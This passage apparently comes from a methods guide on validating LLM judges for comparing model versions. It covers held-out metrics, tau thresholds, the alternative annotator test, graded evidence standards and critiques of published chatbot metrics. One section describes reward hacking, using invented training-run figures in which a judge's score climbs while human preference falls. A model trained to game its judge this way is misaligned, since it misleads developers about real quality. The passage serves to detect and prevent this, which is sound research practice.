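The team should keep a second metric out of training and choose one that differs from the judge as much as possible, such as a judge from another company with its own instructions, or a check of whether code runs. It must not use this metric to train models, filter data or choose checkpoints. If the judge's score rises while the held-out metric falls, the team should stop and ask people. If both rise, the improvement is more likely to be real, but two LLM judges can share an error. The test also has to be large enough, since detecting a 55-to-45 preference with 80% power takes about 780 comparisons,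 nearly ten times as many as Raychev and colleagues used for their second judge.

**Human votes along a training run.** The team saves several checkpoints and compares each with the starting model on the same 500 prompts. These invented results show what over-optimization would look like:

| Training steps | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate for the checkpoint | 56% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 74% |
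| Held-out metric's win rate | 55% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 57% |
| Human win rate | 54% | 58% | 60% | 57% | 52% |

Up to step 400, human preference rises two-thirds of a point for each point the judge's score rises. After step 600, the judge's score keeps rising while human preference falls. The fall from 60% to 52% exceeds the margin of error of about six points for that difference, but the smaller changes could be chance. The votes cost about $2,500. The team picked step 600 for its high score, so it needs new votes on that checkpoint to estimate the real gain.

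The curve applies only to that judge and training method. Collecting new votes and retraining the judge on them can postpone the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

**Triggers.** Thomas and colleagues recommend recording the conditions under which a metric was validated, such as the types of task, the format of the answers and the kinds of users. The team can then see when it has left them:

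| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, version or instructions | Rerun the judge on saved answers that already have human votes |
| The base model or training method | Collect votes on close pairs of the new models |
| The judge's verdicts, or text from its model, entered training | Collect votes along the training run and compare with an unrelated judge |
| Users began to ask for new kinds of tasks | Collect votes on a random sample of the new prompts |
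| The judge's ties became much more common, or its win rates left the range tested | Collect votes on the affected pairs |

Even a small change to the judge can matter. In one test, Farzi and colleagues reused an Auto-ARGUE prompt that checks whether a source supports a sentence, but they used Llama 3.1 instead of 3.3 and combined the verdicts differently. Their ranking of the RAGTIME systems had a tau of only 0.47 with the official one. Rerunning the team's judge on 200 saved pairs in both orders costs between $4 and $20, so the team can do it every week to check for unannounced updates to the model. This will reveal a change in the judge, but the team needs votes on new answers to tell whether the judge still works on new models.

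## A minimum standard of evidence, applied to published metrics

Few developers have time to run every test on a metric, so they need to know how much evidence is enough for a given decision. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, argues that researchers mostly check face validity, or whether the verdicts look plausible. This is a weak check because LLMs can write plausible explanations for wrong verdicts. Researchers have proposed several stricter standards, but each would accept some bad metrics and reject some good ones.

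### A rank correlation of 0.9

Search researchers often accept a new source of relevance judgments if its ranking of systems has a tau of at least 0.9 with the ranking from human judgments. The threshold comes from Voorhees, who observed that rankings based on different human assessors' judgments usually correlate at more than 0.9, and concluded that no finer comparison is possible.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) applies this rule to Jev, a cheap model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. On two collections of legal and legislative documents, Jev's relevance labels exactly matched the experts' only 55% and 65% of the time. But its rankings of search systems had a tau of 0.90 to 0.93 with the experts' rankings, so the paper calls the rankings equivalent. Many of the mismatched labels came from leniency, which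 does little harm to a ranking if it affects all systems about equally. In one collection, Jev marked 45% of the documents that experts had called irrelevant as at least partially relevant.

The rule can accept a metric that is useless for choosing between closely ranked models. Suppose a metric ranks 63 models, as the judges in *JuStRank* did, but swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It misorders 31 pairs, including the top two models, but its tau is still 0.97. The rule would also reject some good evidence. Parry and colleagues' new human judgments would narrowly fail, since they correlated with the original ones at 0.897. With the six models in the team's test, a single misordered pair lowers tau to 0.87, so only a perfect ranking would pass.

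### Principles without a pass mark

Thomas and colleagues propose six principles instead of a number:

1. Define what the metric should measure.
2. Check that it behaves as theory predicts.
3. Check that its results are stable.
4. Compare it with related measures.
5. Test it against gold labels and deliberately damaged outputs.
6. Examine individual results, and accept that some error will remain.

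The second principle matters most for scores with several components. Each component should move the total in the expected direction. For example, a helpfulness score that rises when an answer has more unsupported claims is flawed, even if it correlates with votes.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe the risks of LLM judges and propose tests to measure the harm and guardrails to limit it. One risk is that developers build the judge into the systems it evaluates. In their example, this lowered the judge's tau with the human ranking from 0.84 to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. In a later paper, Dietz draws four conditions from this and related work. The judge should be independent of the systems it scores. It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of one overall verdict. It should rely on material that people prepared and an LLM couldn't guess,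 such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Researchers should collect new human judgments in every round.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds rules for reporting. Researchers should use the same judge, instructions and settings for every system and publish all three. They should also use several judges, and ideally have people check the results on a representative sample.

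A developer could follow all of this good advice, find poor agreement with people, document the result and use the metric anyway. Applied strictly, Dietz's conditions would also exclude some useful judges. The most accurate judge in *JuStRank* gave each answer one overall rating, which violates the condition that questions be narrow. A judge from the same family as the team's model would fail the independence condition, even if human votes showed that it treated the old and new versions alike.

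### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test with a clear pass or fail. It asks whether an LLM represents a group of annotators at least about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the LLM.
2. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the LLM or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts in favor of both.
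3. Calculate ρ(LLM), the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM.
4. Test whether ρ(LLM) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The LLM passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

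Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 pairs of answers, the judge agrees with the other annotators more than the left-out person does on 14 pairs, less on 16, and equally on 70. Then ρ(LLM) is 84% and ρ(person) is 86%. The judge succeeds easily with an ε of 0.2 (p is about 0.001) but fails on the same labels with an ε of 0.1 (p is about 0.07).

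The choice of ε can decide the result. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every LLM passed on every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. The recommended values of ε also let a judge fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers, because experts cost more. That makes sense for a developer on a budget, but a pass could easily mislead a reader who wants to know how accurate the judge is.

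MT-Bench was the only one of the study's ten datasets on which no LLM passed with any of the prompting methods. It was also the only one in which people compared chatbot conversations. But each comparison had only about two expert labels, so excluding one expert usually left just one other to measure agreement against. The failure may be due as much to too little data as to poor LLM judges.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both sets. The LLM passes only if we can be statistically confident that including it increases disagreement by less than 10%, so it fails if there are too few labels to be sure. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers advise against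 using the test when alpha among people is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha is below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were under 0.2, so the test may not suit many of the preferences that developers care about.

A judge can pass both tests and still lead to wrong decisions, because the tests measure agreement on single items, not which model the errors favor. The team's judge would probably pass either one. It agrees with a single vote 71% of the time, while two people agree with each other only 68% of the time. If preferences are evenly split, replacing one of three people with the judge would raise alpha from about 0.36 to 0.40. As shown earlier, a judge this accurate can still pick the worse version on 63% of prompts if all its errors favor that version. A judge that makes many random errors would fail both tests,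 even though it can rank models correctly given enough prompts.

### Should there be one threshold?

The main argument against a universal threshold is that the same number means different things in different tests. Tau rises when the developer adds weak models. Agreement with single votes cannot exceed the noise ceiling, which varies from task to task. Calderon and colleagues likewise argue that no cut-off for accuracy or F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) suits every dataset. The consequences of a mistake vary too. Discarding a decent training run wastes some computing time, while releasing a worse model affects every user.

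But without a threshold, a developer can choose the most flattering statistic after seeing the results. The team could truthfully report a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between its judge's ranking and the human one, correct judgments on all 11 of the more distant pairs, or a tau of 0 on close pairs. A fixed rule makes selective reporting harder and gives readers something they can check without redoing the analysis.

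A reasonable compromise is to set a threshold for each kind of decision before collecting the data, and to compare the metric's performance with people's on the same pairs.

### A standard graded by what is at stake

The grades below are a proposal, and others could defend somewhat different numbers. Each grade includes the requirements of the ones above it.

| Decision | Evidence required |
|---|---|
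| **Rough screening:** discarding clearly weak models | Human votes on a random sample of real prompts. At least ten pairs of models with a clear human winner, with the metric right on at least 90% of them and no significant reversals. No more false alarms than expected when a model is compared with itself. |
| **Development:** choosing between similar versions | About 40 close pairs, on which the metric does significantly better than a coin flip and than always choosing the new version. Enough prompts to detect the smallest difference that matters. Controlled tests with added errors and different lengths. |
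| **Published claims:** reporting that one model is better | Results on data that played no part in choosing the metric. Agreement among people on the same data. The judge's exact version, instructions and settings. Human votes on a sample of the comparison that the claim is about. |
| **Release:** giving a new version to users | Human votes on the two versions themselves. A live experiment that measures an outcome other than approval. Tests for specific harms. |

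Screening needs the least evidence because the differences are large and the team can return to a discarded model. Some current judges would meet the accuracy requirement. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right model in 22 of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner (96%). GPT-6 Luna would fail because half of its significant results were reversals.

Development needs more than 20 pairs, because the human results are also uncertain. With 20 pairs, a metric has to get at least 15 right to do significantly better than a coin flip. Suppose people prefer the better version by 52 to 48 in each pair, and the team collects 300 votes per pair. The votes then identify the better version only about 75% of the time, so even a perfect metric would match them on only about 15 pairs and would fail the test more than a third of the time. With 40 pairs, a metric has to get at least 26 right,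 which a perfect metric would do about 95% of the time.

A metric that matches 26 of those 40 results picks the better version roughly 80% of the time, after allowing for errors in the votes. The test costs $12,000 at a dollar per vote. Detecting a 52-to-48 preference with human votes alone takes about 4,900 votes, so a metric that passed would recover the cost of the test after three decisions. Forty pairs drawn from a chain of successive versions provide somewhat less evidence than 40 separate pairs, because one misjudged version can affect two pairs.

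The metric also has to do better than always choosing the new version because, as in the live experiments, the new version usually wins.

A score from a cheap metric is not enough to justify a release, however well the developer has tested the metric. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which optimized its recommendations for clicks when its real goal was to keep subscribers. The clicks came from real users, but optimizing for them still led the company in the wrong direction. A cheap metric can still help at this stage by making estimates from a limited number of human votes more precise, or by finding answers that a person should read.

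### Choose the metric on one dataset and report it on another

A developer who tries many judges and reports the best one will overestimate its accuracy, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose the developer writes 20 versions of the judge's instructions, and each would agree with people on 71% of pairs in the long run. On 500 pairs, each measured rate has a standard error of two points. If the errors were independent, the best version would appear to agree with people about 75% of the time. In practice the overestimate would be smaller, because all 20 versions judge the same answers and make many of the same mistakes.

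The problem is worse with close pairs because there are few of them. If 20 judges each flipped a coin on 20 close pairs, the best one would get about 14 right on average, which is a tau of 0.4. That is higher than most of the published metrics scored on pairs with gaps under two points.

Omar and colleagues' results show how much the choice of instructions can matter. They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, with up to five prompting techniques. With the default technique, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35.3%. The pass rate was no higher than 41.3% with any single technique, but it rose to 47.3% when the researchers counted a pass with at least one technique. Some of this increase is probably real, because different tasks suit different instructions, but some is luck, because a judge is more likely to pass if it gets more attempts.

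Fernandes and Pereira give a smaller example in their second experiment, in which Jev re-sorted search results. They tried seven sets of instructions on one collection of legal documents. The best set raised nDCG by 13% and the worst by 8%. The paper's summary gives the 13% figure, which was measured on the same 46 queries used to identify the best set.

The remedy is to split the human votes before testing anything. The team can use one part to choose the judge, its instructions and any correction for length, then test that combination once on the other part. The two parts should contain different models as well as different prompts. Otherwise the team may choose instructions that happen to suit the models it already has. If the judge fails and the team revises it, the next test needs new votes, because the old ones have influenced the revision.

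### Four published metrics

The table applies this standard to three well-known chatbot metrics and to Jev. Jev judges search results rather than chatbot answers, but it is a recent judge that passed the 0.9 rule.

| Metric | Evidence in its own paper | Later evidence | Main gaps | Age and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena; tests with longer and shorter answers | Tau of 0.87 over all pairs and 0.20 for gaps under two points | Close pairs, user outcomes | 2024; still common in research papers in 2025 |
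| Arena-Hard | Correlation of 98.6% with human rankings; separates three times as many pairs as MT-Bench | Tau of 0.77 over all pairs and 0.21 for gaps under two points; training on Arena data doubled one model's score | Close pairs, user outcomes | 2024; current use unclear |
| WildBench | Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena for top models on hard tasks | Tau of 0.82 over all pairs and 0.44 for gaps under ten points | Close pairs, user outcomes | 2024; current use unclear |
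| Jev | Tau of 0.90 to 0.93 on 15 and 16 search systems; exact agreement of 53 to 65% on four collections | None yet | Close pairs, new samples of queries, controlled tests, user outcomes | 2026; new |

AlpacaEval has the most evidence about single answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated the original version against about 20,000 human annotations. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one small model's win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length requested in the instructions, even with the length correction by Dubois and colleagues. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since an answer can be too short or too long. Still, six points is three times the improvement that papers typically report on this metric.

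The three chatbot metrics are accurate enough for rough screening of the models they were tested on. A tau of 0.77 to 0.87 means they order 88 to 93% of all pairs correctly, and they presumably do better on pairs with a clear human winner. None meets the requirement for development, given the low correlations Xu and colleagues found on close pairs. The evidence also comes only from models released in 2024 or earlier, so by Dietz's reasoning, using the metrics on current models is extrapolation until someone repeats the comparison with new human votes.

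Jev passes the search field's rule but has not met the proposed standard, even for screening. Its paper doesn't show which pairs of systems had a clear winner according to the experts, or how the rankings would change with other queries. One of the two collections used for the rankings has only 46 queries. Fernandes and Pereira could probably check both with the data they already have.

### The report for the example metric

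The team can now put its results in one place.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Decide after each training round whether to replace the old version |
| Preference measured | The answer the prompt's writer would rather have received, after reading both and checking important facts |
| Agreement between two people | 68%, with a margin of error of five points |
| Judge's agreement with single votes | 71%, which implies about 85% agreement with the majority |
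| Ranking of six models | 13 of 15 pairs correct; tau 0.73, tau_AP 0.50 |
| Close pairs | 2 of 4 correct; tau 0 |
| Smallest significant lead with 500 prompts | 4.4 points, or 6.4 after correcting for 15 tests |
| Added factual errors | The original wins 56% of the time against one error, 71% against two and 93% against four |
| Effect of longer answers, in log-odds | 0.30 for the judge, 0.20 for people |
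| Past live experiments | Right in 30 of 40; identified 8 of 14 harmful changes |
| Human labels saved | About 18% |
| After 1,000 steps of training on its verdicts | Judge's win rate 74%, human win rate 52% |
| Still to do | Compare a model with itself; test the judge on prompts and models that played no part in choosing it |

The judge can be used to screen for large differences, provided that comparing a model with itself reveals no fault. It ordered all 11 of the more distant pairs correctly. Its scores differed by at least 15 points in nine of those pairs and by about five points in the other two, with none in between. The team can therefore discard a training run that trails by 15 points with some confidence, but it should be more careful with one that trails by eight.

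The team should not use the judge to choose between successive fine-tuned versions. Two correct results out of four are no evidence that it can do this well, though they don't prove that it can't. Its weak response to single factual errors is another reason for doubt.

The live experiments don't change this conclusion. The judge did not clearly beat always choosing the new version, and it missed six of the 14 harmful changes. Those experiments also had clear winners, so they leave out the smallest differences.

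For now, people have to make the final choice. The team can get by with fewer votes if it waits until several improvements have accumulated, since detecting a two-point lead takes about 4,900 votes but a four-point lead takes only about 1,225. If the team keeps those votes and the judge's verdicts on the same answers, each decision also provides one of the 40 pairs needed to test the judge properly.
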